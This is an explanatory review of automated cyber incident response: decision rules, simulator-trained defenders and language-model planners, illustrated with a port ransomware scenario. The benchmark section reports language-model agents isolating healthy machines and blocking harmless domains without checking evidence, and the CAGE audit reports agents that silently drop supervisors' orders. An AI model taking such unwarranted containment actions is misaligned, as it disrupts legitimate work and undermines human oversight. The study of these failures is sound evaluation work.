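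Records of past responses can improve these entries. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same action can have different effects in different incidents. Their software checks the environment before and after each action. It stores the earlier state, the stage of the response and the confirmed effect, then retrieves both effective and high-risk actions from similar situations. On simulated incidents held back for testing, the whole system scored 0.95 for defence, about 10 percent better than the next best system. The records were only one part of the system, so the gain can't be credited to them alone. For the port, even a short history of what failed when someone blocked a connection would be better than a guess.

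OASIS also leaves the details of rollback to organisations. It says that they usually reverse a temporary measure, such as a quarantine, once they have fixed the underlying problem.

The list should always include watching and gathering evidence. Mepham (2018), in *Dynamic Cyber-Incident Response*, criticised standard response models for trying to contain or neutralise every incident as quickly as possible. He argued that defenders can learn an attacker's techniques and capabilities from a live incident, and should weigh that knowledge against the risk. His support tool has since helped train military planners. At the port, watching might reveal which other accounts the intruder holds, so that the SOC can disable them all at once, but it might also give the intruder time to obtain more.

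### Why the safest response can be the wrong one

When a system compares responses, it has to count the work that each one would interrupt. If it minimised only security risk, it would disconnect every machine at the port. This would keep attackers from reaching the cranes, but the cranes would also stop receiving their schedules. Counting the cost of carrying out a response as well wouldn't prevent this, because unplugging a vital server costs almost nothing.

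Motzek and Möller (2016), in *Probabilistic Mission Defense and Assurance*, proposed separating the work into generating responses, assessing their effects on the mission and selecting among them. They objected to methods that produce a single "optimal" answer without showing how they reached it. This separation would let the port replace a playbook library with a language model and keep the same assessment. Even a perfect selection rule can only choose among the responses that were generated. If the system made a bad choice, engineers could find out whether it had failed to generate a good option, misjudged one or applied the wrong selection rule.

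A good assessment should also cover recovery. *Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (Soikkeli, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) models which weaknesses an attacker could exploit next and which services depend on each component. For each possible patch, the method forecasts service losses and recovery costs with and without it. The calculation includes the patch's immediate downtime, its protection against later attacks and its direct cost. The method applies the patch with the largest net benefit, if that benefit is positive.

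The example is a small firm with a web shop and an order-tracking app. An attacker has exploited a component that the app needs, and the app is down. If the firm followed a rule of always containing the attack, it would next patch a healthy component that the web shop needs, because the attacker could reach it. But patching takes that component offline, so the firm would temporarily lose both services. It may do better to repair the first component at once and accept some risk that the attacker spreads to the healthy one.

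Soikkeli and colleagues tested the method on 300 randomly generated networks, with 100 simulated attacks on each. When the defenders detected attacks immediately, the method cost 53 to 54 percent less than the containment rule and almost the same as a simpler rule that always patches the weakness the attacker has just used. When the defenders missed the first two steps of the attack, the method cost 18 to 20 percent less than the patching rule, because the attacker had reached more of the network and there were more choices to make.

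The large advantage over containment should be treated with some caution. Soikkeli and colleagues built the containment rule themselves from an impact assessment method whose creators had never proposed using it to choose responses automatically. Patching was also the only countermeasure tested, so the results don't cover blocking a connection or isolating a machine. The model counts lost service but not stolen data, and letting an attack continue during repairs is much less attractive if the attacker is copying customs records.

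### Comparing three responses at the port

The port can compare its options by expected loss, the average loss over many situations like this one. Let q be the probability that the renaming on server A is a real attack. The losses below are invented and could be in thousands of euros.

If nobody responds, the port loses 100 in a real attack and nothing in a migration. Isolating server A always loses 20 in crane work, plus another 10 from files already encrypted if the attack is real. Blocking the connection loses 3. Against a real attack, blocking works six times in ten, and the port still loses the 10 from encrypted files. The other four times it fails, and the port loses the full 100. The average further loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46.

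| Response | Loss if it is a migration | Average loss if it is an attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 100 | 100q |
| Block one connection | 3 | 49 | 3 + 46q |
| Isolate server A | 20 | 30 | 20 + 10q |

Watching and blocking have the same expected loss when 100q = 3 + 46q, which gives q = 0.056. Blocking and isolation have the same expected loss when 3 + 46q = 20 + 10q, which gives q = 0.47. The port should watch if q is below 0.056, block the connection if q is between 0.056 and 0.47, and isolate the server if q is above 0.47. For a 40 percent chance of an attack, blocking has the lowest expected loss, at 21.4, compared with 24 for isolation and 40 for watching.

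The lower threshold allows the system to block connections that are probably legitimate. If it blocks a connection whenever q is 0.1, nine out of ten blocks will hit legitimate work. Each block still has a lower expected loss than watching, 7.6 against 10, because the rare attack causes a much larger loss than an interrupted migration. A high rate of false containment therefore does not prove that the decision rule is bad, but the port must have measured the loss from a false block properly. If staff spend half a day repairing each broken migration, the true figure may be much higher than 3.

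These answers also change with the mission. Like MITRE's simulation, Mepham's model lets the value of an asset change over time. Suppose a ship has just berthed, and isolating server A now means a loss of 40 in crane work instead of 20. The expected loss from isolation becomes 40 + 10q. Blocking would then be better than isolation at every value of q. Even if an attack were certain, the expected loss would be 49 with blocking and 50 with isolation. When the quay is empty and isolation means a loss of only 5 in crane work, blocking is never the best choice, and the port should switch directly from watching to isolation at q = 0.056.

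An attack may also do more harm while a ship is at the quay. If the harm from a real attack and the harm from isolation both double, isolation is again the best response when q is above 0.51. An organisation that updates its estimates of the harm from its responses but not from attacks will become too reluctant to act when its work matters most.

### Gathering evidence before acting

The figure of 100q assumes that watching never changes what the port does. Suppose software can open a sample of the renamed files and tell for certain whether they are encrypted. The system would then isolate server A if the attack was real, with a loss of 30, and leave it alone otherwise. The expected loss is 30q, plus any damage during the test. At q = 0.4, that is 12 before any such damage, compared with 21.4 for blocking at once. The test is worth doing if the delay adds less than 23.5 to the loss from a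 real attack.

In hindsight, though, the test always looks like a waste of time, because immediate isolation would have been quicker if the activity was an attack, and doing nothing would have been fine if it was a migration. A developer who scored the system's past decisions this way would teach it never to investigate.

Ruzbahani measured how much this matters in his simulated chemical plant. In one typical case, a group of sensor readings stops changing because either a network link has failed or an electronic module has frozen. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module takes about an hour, but tracing the link takes two minutes. If the operator repairs the wrong part, the plant may drift towards an emergency shutdown. Ruzbahani copied the simulation at 9,908 such decision points and tried every available action from the same starting point.

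When he scored the actions with the true cause already known, gathering evidence was best in only 1.1 to 1.3 percent of decisions. For cases in which the defender could not tell whether the link or the module was the cause, he then ran each action under both causes and weighted the results by how likely each cause was, given the evidence at that moment. Gathering evidence was best in 15.5 percent of these cases, and in 33.1 percent of a harder set with no backup channel for the readings.

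Ruzbahani also trained the same type of decision rule on both kinds of score. Training on the second kind cut the average extra cost over the best available action by 27 percent in the ambiguous hard cases without a backup channel. In the ordinary mix of incidents, the gain was small and not statistically significant. All the incidents were faults, not attacks. Unlike a fault, an intruder on server A might deliberately mislead a test by leaving the sampled files intact and encrypting the rest. The port should rely less on a test if an attacker could predict it or tamper with it.

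### What average losses hide

The expected loss of 21.4 for blocking at q = 0.4 averages three very different outcomes. The port has a 60 percent chance of losing 3, a 24 percent chance of losing 13, and a 16 percent chance of losing 103, which happens if the attack is real and the block fails. With isolation it loses either 20 or 30. A large company that handles hundreds of incidents a year might reasonably choose blocking for its lower average loss, but a small port that could not survive a loss of 103 should prefer isolation.

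The port could add a limit to its rule, such as no more than a 5 percent chance of losing over 60. Watching then becomes unacceptable above q = 0.05 and blocking above q = 0.125, so the port would isolate server A at a much lower probability of attack than 0.47. This would leave many more cranes idle. A limit on the worst possible loss, regardless of its probability, would be too strict, because the port would have to isolate the server even for alerts with only a one in a thousand chance of being real.

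The probability q is itself uncertain, but a single choice by expected loss depends only on its average. If q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, each response has the same expected loss as when q is exactly 0.4. The danger is that this average is wrong. Blocking the connection when q is really 0.6 gives an expected loss 4.6 higher than isolating the server would, while isolating the server when q is really 0.2 gives one 9.8 higher than blocking would. Blocking is therefore the safer choice if the port knows only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

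The success rate of a response deserves as much scrutiny as q, since it is often a guess too. If blocking stops the attack three times in ten instead of six, its expected loss at q = 0.4 rises from 21.4 to 32.2, and isolation becomes the better choice. A system with a precise estimate of q may still choose badly if it takes the success rate from a product brochure.

Some harms can't be reversed or reasonably priced. Staff can repeat an interrupted migration, but they can't recover the contents of a server's memory after switching it off, or make leaked customs records secret again. If the port adds all costs into a single total, a large enough saving in crane time could outweigh either loss. To avoid this, the port can rule out certain outcomes before it compares costs, for instance by never switching off a server until someone has copied its memory. It can also give some preference to responses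 that leave other choices open. If a block fails, the SOC can still isolate the server a few minutes later. Planning over several steps would count this advantage, which the single-step calculation leaves out.

### Keeping several measures apart

When harms are hard to price, a system can also compare responses on separate measures and discard only those that another response dominates. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining responses are called Pareto-efficient.

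At q = 0.4, the port could measure the expected loss from the attack separately from the disruption caused by the response. Watching scores 40 and 0, blocking 18.4 and 3, and isolation 4 and 20. No option is better than another on both measures, so all three stay on the list. Suppose disconnecting the port's whole network would score 4 and 80. Isolation dominates it, with the same expected loss and less disruption, so the port can discard it without deciding how much an hour of crane time is worth compared with an encrypted file.

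In their 2017 study of the energy distributor, Motzek and colleagues applied this idea with a financial measure and an operational one. The operational measure was the probability of harm to the mission in the short, middle and long term. The financial measure was the return on response investment (RORI):

RORI = 100 × (yearly loss from the attack × share of risk removed − yearly cost of the response) ÷ (yearly cost of the response + yearly cost of the infrastructure)

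The analysis of the attack on the company's database assumed a loss of €1 million per attack and twelve attacks a year, and it evaluated 797 combinations of actions. The plan with the highest RORI, 97.1, combined nine actions and had a 40.8 percent probability of harming the mission in the short term. A plan with six of those actions had a RORI of 82.9 and a 10.8 percent probability of harm. Ranking the plans by RORI alone would not show that the company could cut the probability of harm by almost three-quarters by giving up about 15 percent of the best financial return.

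Motzek and colleagues selected the six-action plan automatically. Their procedure starts with the best result on each measure and gradually lets plans fall short by the same fraction of each measure's scale, until at least one plan qualifies on all of them. They argue that this avoids the bias of adding the measures together, because a plan can't make up for a very bad result on one measure with small gains on the others.

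The procedure keeps a very bad result from being hidden in a total, but it still involves a value judgement. It treats a shortfall of 15 percentage points in the probability of harm as equal to a shortfall of 15 percent of the RORI scale, which a hospital might find absurd. Operational harm also has more chances to rule out a plan, because three of the measures are operational and one is financial. RORI uses yearly figures, so it suits choosing lasting protections better than deciding how to respond to a single immediate attack.

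A port manager with ten minutes could choose among the remaining responses using knowledge that isn't in any model, such as a promise to a particular shipping line. Software that must choose within ten seconds needs a rule set in advance, so the port's managers would have to decide how much disruption they will accept for a given reduction in risk, and revise that decision when the port's work changes.

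## How can it plan ahead while the attacker keeps moving?

The port's calculations so far treat the response to the renaming on server A as a single choice. In a real incident, the intruder carries on after the port blocks a connection, and the port can respond again. A system that plans ahead chooses its first action partly by considering what it will learn from that action and what it could still do afterwards.

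### Deciding with a partial view of the network

Researchers usually model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state is the true condition of the network, including which machines the intruder controls. The defender can't see it and must rely on observations, such as alerts and test results. After each action, including waiting, the state changes with probabilities that cover both the effect of the action and the intruder's next move. Each step also brings a reward or a loss. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a defender who knew the state could ignore earlier events.

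Since it doesn't know the state, the defender keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After an action a and an observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum is the predicted probability that the network is in state s′ after the action. The first factor gives more weight to states that would make the observation likely, and the defender then scales the results to add up to 1. The best plan maps each belief to the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the incident.

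The port can plan two steps ahead using the invented losses from the earlier comparison. With a 40 percent chance of an attack, blocking server A's connection to the shared storage had an expected loss of 21.4, mainly because a failed block meant losing the full 100. Suppose the system now watches the storage for ten minutes after the block and isolates server A if files there start changing again. A failed block then means losing 3 for the block, 20 in lost crane work, 10 for files already encrypted and perhaps 15 for files encrypted during the wait. The total is 48 instead of 103, which lowers the plan's expected loss to 12.6. Isolating the server at once would still have an expected loss of 24.

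If the alerts reveal only three out of four failed blocks, the expected loss rises to 14.8. Before the wait, the system estimates a 16 percent chance that an attack is getting round the block. Ten minutes without an alert reduce this only to about 5 percent, so the system should keep watching.

The plan also depends on how the intruder reacts. With the losses above and reliable alerts, blocking first is better than immediate isolation even if an attack is certain. But an intruder who notices the block may encrypt faster. If the ten-minute wait then leads to a loss of 40 instead of 15, immediate isolation is better when the probability of an attack is above 71 percent.

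Exact planning quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. If each of twenty machines can be clean, partly compromised or fully under the intruder's control, the network has about 3.5 billion possible states. Researchers therefore approximate, either by training a policy in a simulator before any attack or by having the system simulate a limited number of possible futures during the incident.

### Training defenders in a simulator

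The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded one of the largest efforts to train such policies, the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, from 2022 to 2025. It was meant for military equipment that goes to the front line without a cyber specialist. Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led the work, placed over 100 research tasks with suppliers, worth more than £20 million in total, according to its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*.

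The programme's first agent learned to handle a simple denial-of-service attack in a simulator called PrimAITE. Its developers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that improves a policy in small steps. They compared the agent with rules written with a specialist who had more than ten years' experience, and it did better than the rules in only about half of the cases. However, when the developers added new defensive actions to the simulator, the agent soon learned to use them almost perfectly, while rewriting the rules would have taken too much work to be practical. The agent also adapted to a mistake in the network's configuration that the rules had missed.

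Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, simulated the system that controls a ship's machinery, such as its propulsion and chilled water. The defending agents could contain an infected part, remove the infection or restore the part to service. A single agent rarely won, but teams found winning strategies more than 95 percent of the time while seeing only 75 percent of the alerts. Teams could still learn a successful defence when each action had only a 50 percent chance of working. In one team, one agent handled containment and the other handled removal, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

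These results suggest that a learned policy can cope with missing information. But the simulated alerts went missing at random, whereas a skilled intruder would try to suppress the ones that matter most.

Another ARCD project, the Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA), was tested against a real attack on a physical testbed of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. When the attacker set up a hidden control channel and later tried to guess passwords, VIRA blocked specific connections from the offending machine and left the rest of the network running. Its developers judged these actions comparable to a human defender's. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small testbed, and the developers reported examples of good actions but no success rate.

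By 2024, the programme's trained agents had successfully defended networks of up to about twenty nodes, while real networks can have thousands. In a more promising early result, agents that had trained on nine nodes and shared their beliefs with each other won 88.4 percent of the time on a network of fifty.

In its last year, the programme moved some agents out of the simulator. Frazer-Nash reports that Dstl and the engineering company BMT deployed the ship defenders on a physical replica of a Royal Navy control system, with an extra software layer connecting the agents to the equipment. Frazer-Nash believes this was a world first for military industrial control systems. VIRA ran on a Dstl drone, and initial field trials showed that it could carry out its responses. The newsletter doesn't report how often either system made the right choice.

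The successor to ARCD focuses less on autonomous action. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced a two-year project to improve situational awareness for human users and possibly, later, for AI users.

### What the CAGE challenges measure

Defenders trained in different simulators are hard to compare. The CAGE challenges, run by a research partnership between the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, give everyone the same simulator. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth and latest challenge, which tests teams of learning agents on an enterprise network.

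In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), five agents each defend part of a network. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, and simulated users occasionally let it in elsewhere by falling for a phishing message. The defenders can analyse a machine, set up decoys, remove malware, restore a machine or block traffic between zones. They lose points when users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. The layout changes from one run to the next, so a defender can't memorise it.

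Hand-written rules won the original competition. The best learned defender finished fifth, according to its developers in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). Learned defenders have since become the usual standard of comparison. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski reran the two whose code is public. Scores closer to zero are better. KEEP scored −191 and H-MARL Expert scored −131, both close to their published results.

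Rice and colleagues then found that the simulator deducts one point every time a defender orders a machine restored, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. In a direct comparison, this penalty accounted for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so H-MARL's lead came mostly from ordering fewer restorations. Chance also affects the scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and its average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6 points, more than the 4.65-point gap between first and second place on the official leaderboard.

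The audit also found that agents can be hard to correct while they work. Restoring a machine takes five time steps. If another command arrives for the same agent during that time, the simulator discards it without an error message. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervising program that ordered restorations, but only 61 percent of its orders took effect with KEEP and 36 percent with H-MARL. When the program waited until each agent was free, almost all its orders took effect and both teams lost far fewer points.

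### Simulating the consequences of each response

A policy trained in a simulator can use only the actions the simulator contains, while a language model can propose others and doesn't need training on each network. In one ARCD project, a GPT-4 agent with no such training won 90 percent of its runs in the ship simulation and all of its runs in PrimAITE. In another, a team of language-model agents scored better than a reinforcement-learning defender but often took unpredictable or inappropriate actions. A system can filter these out by simulating the outcome of each proposed action before choosing one.

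Kim Hammar, Tansu Alpcan and Emil Lupu turned the fine-tuned model from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* into a planner of this kind. The model has 14 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The planner tracks recovery with six entries that each change from 0 to 1 when a stage is complete.

| Stage | What completing it could mean at the port |
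|---|---|
| Containment | The attack can no longer spread from server A |
| Assessment | The SOC knows which machines and accounts the intruder reached |
| Preservation | The SOC has copied server A's memory and disk |
| Eviction | The intruder has no working account or malware left |
| Hardening | The port has closed the weakness that let the intruder in |
| Restoration | Server A is running and the cranes receive their schedules |

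Recovery starts in state (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ends in state (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Recovery time is measured in actions, not minutes. The logs don't show the true state, so the language model estimates it.

In the tests, the model proposed three actions at each step. For each one, it predicted the resulting state, then kept proposing further actions and predicting their results until all six entries were 1. It ran this simulation three times per action. The planner then chose the action with the shortest average recovery, updated the state and started again. If the model proposed resetting the password on an unrelated printer at the port, the simulation should show no change in the six entries, and the planner would prefer an action that made progress.

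Hammar and his co-authors define a hallucinated action as one that doesn't change the expected time left until recovery. They prove that the planner will avoid such actions if at least one proposal is useful, it runs enough simulations, and

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest amount by which a useful action shortens the expected recovery time. ‖J‖ is the longest true expected recovery time from any state, and ‖J̃‖ is the longest that the model predicts. η is an upper bound on the total error in the model's predicted probabilities for the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2.

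This condition is very demanding. If every useful action saves at least one step and neither expected recovery time ever exceeds ten steps, η must be below 1/220, or about 0.0045. The model would have to predict the effect of every action in every state almost perfectly, and few real networks are that predictable. The proof also assumes that any action that isn't hallucinated shortens recovery, so it doesn't cover actions that make things worse, such as wiping the only good backup.

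A second result gives the probability that all N proposals are hallucinated, and therefore useless. If the proposals are independent and each has probability h of being hallucinated, this probability is hᴺ. For h = 0.2 and three proposals, it is 0.008. But developers have to estimate h from a sample. With the paper's 30 sampled actions, they can be 99 percent confident only that h is no more than 0.28 above the observed rate. If two of the 30 were hallucinated, h could be as high as 0.34, and the probability that all three proposals are hallucinated could be as high as about 0.04.

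Extra proposals helped less than the formula implies. The measured hallucination rate fell roughly linearly, not exponentially, as the number of proposals grew. The authors attribute this to running only three simulations per action. Another possible reason is that a model that misreads an incident may make the same mistake in every proposal.

The planner still did well against much larger general-purpose models. The test used logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, along with five false alarms. An action with unnecessary steps counted double.

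| System | Average recovery time, in actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| The planner | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 4.2% |

The planner's average was 17 percent shorter than Gemini 2.5's and 22 percent shorter than o3's. The advantage varied a lot between datasets, and on one of them o3 was marginally faster, with 12.7 actions against the planner's 12.8. The planner's average rose to 20.9 without the lookahead, which was worse than any of the larger models, and to 25.7 without the fine-tuning.

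In two simulated incidents, one of them from the second CAGE challenge, the planner recovered about as quickly as a policy trained with PPO. The PPO policy needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, while the planner needed none but took longer to make each decision. Its creators recommend that, in most cases, a person check its proposals before they are carried out.

Later systems try to simulate the future more reliably. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a method that checks each proposal against the system's constraints and predicted outcomes. An organisation can control the risk of hallucination by setting how consistent a proposal must be. On four public datasets, recovery times were up to 30 percent shorter than with leading general-purpose models.

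*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* treats the problem as a full POMDP. Its main practical weakness is that simulating a complex network with a language model can take a long time. A plan that was good when the simulation began may be out of date by the time it ends.

A digital twin, a working software copy of the network, lets the system check its plans without relying on the language model's own predictions. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, simulation in the twin sets the overall strategy, a small language model turns the strategy into commands, and the twin tests those commands before they are executed. Over three attack scenarios on a testbed, the system recovered about 90 percent of the time, and its recovery actions took 15 percent less time to execute. The system can still plan against the wrong attack if the language model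 misidentifies the intruder's tactics. At the port, a perfect copy of server A wouldn't help much if the system was simulating ransomware while the intruder was copying customs records.

### Moving to real networks and new attackers

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. One reason is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the environment an agent trains in and the one it works in. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides this gap into how well the environment imitates the network, its users and its attackers, and how well the designers have modelled the task. Training takes less computing in a simple simulator, but the agent may learn to exploit features that only the simulator has. In CAGE, for example, restoring a machine always takes five steps. At the port, it might take one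 hour or two days, depending on whether the backup works.

It can be hard to judge which defences learned in simulation will work against real attackers, as decoys show. Claypoole (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, found that decoys in the second CAGE challenge blocked up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. Relying on decoys therefore makes sense for a policy trained there, but real intruders may recognise them more often than the simulated attacker did.

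Several projects now test agents on networks of virtual machines running real software. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the defending agents train in a simulator and then defend such a network while attackers and ordinary users are active on it. A translation program converts network events into a format the agent can process and converts the agent's decisions into commands. This program needs as much testing as the policy, because if it reported a failed isolation as successful, even an excellent policy would choose its next step based on wrong information.

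Training on the more realistic network would narrow the gap, but each trial takes much longer there than in a simple simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) reduces the number of trials needed on the network by learning a model of how it behaves and doing most of the training inside that model. Its "operational network" runs real software with simulated users, but it is not a production network with real attackers.

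Changes in network layout now seem more manageable. One ARCD project trained defenders on up to 20 different networks and found that more variety improved their results on 20 networks they hadn't seen. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) converts a network of any size into a fixed-size summary, so the same policy can defend a larger or smaller network without retraining.

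New attackers are harder to prepare for. Rice and colleagues kept the CAGE attacker's set of actions but made it take control of machines faster, return to those it already held and spend more time on disruption. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Some of the drop was unavoidable, since a more destructive attacker does more harm against any defence. Even so, a good score against the standard attacker poorly predicted how much the network would lose to this one.

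A tougher test is to train an attacker to beat a particular defender. BAE Systems did this for ARCD and found that the winner of the second CAGE challenge was highly exploitable. Exploitability is how much an attacker gains by switching from its usual tactics to the best ones it can find against that defender. A poster by Frazer-Nash (2024) reports that training against such attackers cut one defender's exploitability from 39.5 to −12.5, meaning that the new attacker could no longer find tactics better than its usual ones. That is a substantial improvement, but the figure depends on how well the attacker was trained, and a human intruder may find a weakness that the trained attacker missed.

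### Rewarding the whole mission

A policy can transfer perfectly to a real network and still harm the mission if its reward leaves out something important. In ARCD's convoy project, a crewed lorry leads several driverless ones, and the defenders respond to attacks on the vehicles' communications. The designers based the reward directly on the mission, giving points for what each vehicle delivered.

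| What happens to the vehicle | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrives on time with its cargo | 5 |
| Arrives late with its cargo | 4 |
| Arrives without its cargo, on time or late | 2 |
| Doesn't arrive | 0 |

These numbers determine how much risk the agents should accept. Suppose a vehicle that stops to repair its navigation is certain to deliver its cargo, but late, which earns 4 points. Driving on earns 5 points if the vehicle arrives and none if it is lost. The agents should stop if the chance of losing the vehicle by driving on is above 20 percent. If the cargo were blood for a field hospital, a late delivery might be worth much less than 4 points, and the agents should then stop only if the chance of loss were much higher.

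Rewarding only the final result keeps the designers from building their own ideas about good defence into the score. But it slows learning, because the agents make many decisions before they receive any points, and it is hard to determine which ones helped. In the published tests, the convoy's defenders met the low standard of doing better than agents that acted at random.

The language-model planner has a simpler objective, which is to minimize the number of actions until recovery. Isolating server A and blocking one of its connections each count as one action, even if only the first stops the cranes. Restoration is one of the six stages, so the objective includes bringing the service back, but it doesn't reward keeping the service running in the meantime. Its creators suggest adding other measures. For the port, the most useful addition would be the crane hours lost along each simulated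 path.

Combining several aims in one reward fixes the trade-off between them before training. In another ARCD project, the defence company Roke instead used a version of the second CAGE challenge to train a set of policies, each with a different balance between stopping the attacker and keeping services available. The port could use a cautious policy while a ship is at the quay and a more aggressive one when the quay is empty, but someone would still have to decide when to switch.

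None of these rewards will work without simulated users. If nobody in the simulator needs server A, the agent will learn to isolate it freely, just as it would if the reward left out the cranes.

An independent evaluation can test for this fault. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how the company tested ARCD agents on a simulated military communication network and then in a more realistic environment. The company measured how well different groups of users achieved their objectives with no attack and no defender, during an attack, and after the defender tried to recover the network. It also ran the defender with no attack, so any loss in that test came from the defender. The port could do the same on a copy of its network by running an approved migration and counting how often the agent stops the cranes.

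## How often do language-model agents act against the wrong target?

Several researchers have counted how often language-model agents get an incident wrong. An agent at the port could miss an attack on server A, which is a failure of detection. It could recognise the attack but also isolate healthy machines, which is a failure of restraint. Or it could lack data that would have settled the question, such as tonight's change record. These failures need different remedies. A more capable model may detect more attacks, but it can't use a change record it has no access to.

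### False containment in OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures restraint by giving agents working containment tools in a simulated company and scoring their actions rather than their written reports. Every episode contains a real attack. A second language model plays the attacker, and software makes it follow a fixed sequence: it sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. The defending agent has 15 steps, and in each it can search logs, open an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report. The attack continues unless the agent contains it.

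The main measure is the share of episodes with at least one false containment. If an agent isolates both the attacked server and a healthy one, the episode counts toward this share even though the attack was contained. Barnes also measured how many containment actions came after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Isolating the right server still fails this check if the agent had not first opened a trusted record that mentions it.

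The first test ran four models through 40 episodes each. The models took containment action in 62.5 to 100 percent of episodes and made at least one false containment in 45 to 82.5 percent. They made about four false containments for every ten correct ones. Only 37.5 to 54.2 percent of actions followed trusted evidence about the target. Whenever a model acted, it had identified the real threat, so Barnes concluded that the models could detect attacks but lacked restraint.

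Barnes then tested four more models and published the combined results in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). The table converts the percentages for episodes into counts out of 40.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a false containment | Actions that followed trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 62.6% | 7.8 |
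| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 26.7% | 10.6 |

Sonnet 4.5 looks like one of the two most restrained models because it more often took no action. Its low overall rate of false containment did not come from choosing its targets better. It contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the last stage in all 15. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it made a false containment in 18, or 72 percent. DeepSeek's rate in the episodes where it acted was 70 percent.

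The two newest Claude models checked the evidence more often than the others but still made false containments in almost every episode. This can happen partly because the evidence measure records only whether the agent looked. At the port, an agent could read server A's log, find nothing wrong, isolate the server anyway and pass. The project's leaderboard, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), ranks models by this measure, which puts Sonnet 4.6 first despite 37 episodes with a false containment. Reading the evidence and false-containment columns together gives a better basis for choosing a model.

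GPT-5.2 kept mistakenly isolating the machine that an attacker would typically move to next, and it blocked harmless billing and personnel domains. Barnes thinks the models learned from their training text that such targets are worth containing early, and so acted before checking the details of the case. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by changing the training.

These rates are best read as evidence of a tendency in early 2026, because newer models have since replaced all eight. The samples are also small, so a measured rate of 45 percent in 40 episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 31 to 60 percent. Some episodes may be repeats, since Barnes lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty level used. The models ran on their default settings, so Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no extended reasoning before they answered. There is no human baseline, so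 the results don't show whether an analyst limited to 15 steps would have done better.

OpenSec also has no episodes without an attack, so it doesn't test how an agent handles false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (2026) does, with 794 tests built from 129 real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1 percent of real attacks but rejected only 73.4 percent of false alarms. That is within the range of 70 to 80 percent observed for human analysts, but because real attacks are rare, it is a serious problem for an agent that acts alone. If 10 of every 1,000 alerts at the port were real attacks, the agent would correctly detect about 10 attacks and mistake about 263 false alarms for attacks. Everyday false alarms may be easier to reject than those in the test, but they would have to be much easier before the port could let the agent isolate a server every time it detects an attack.

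### Faster containment of fewer attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) compared automatic containment with human review in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. Ordinary software combines weak signals from 35 kinds of log into alerts, and a language model then judges each alert. The simulation includes harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

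The test covered 73 attacks. When a simulated person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 of them, in a median of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, the system isolated the affected user or machine whenever the model called an alert malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model called benign and left the rest for a person to review. This version contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and needed 6 reviews a day. It took 16 containment actions a day, 2 of them against legitimate activity.

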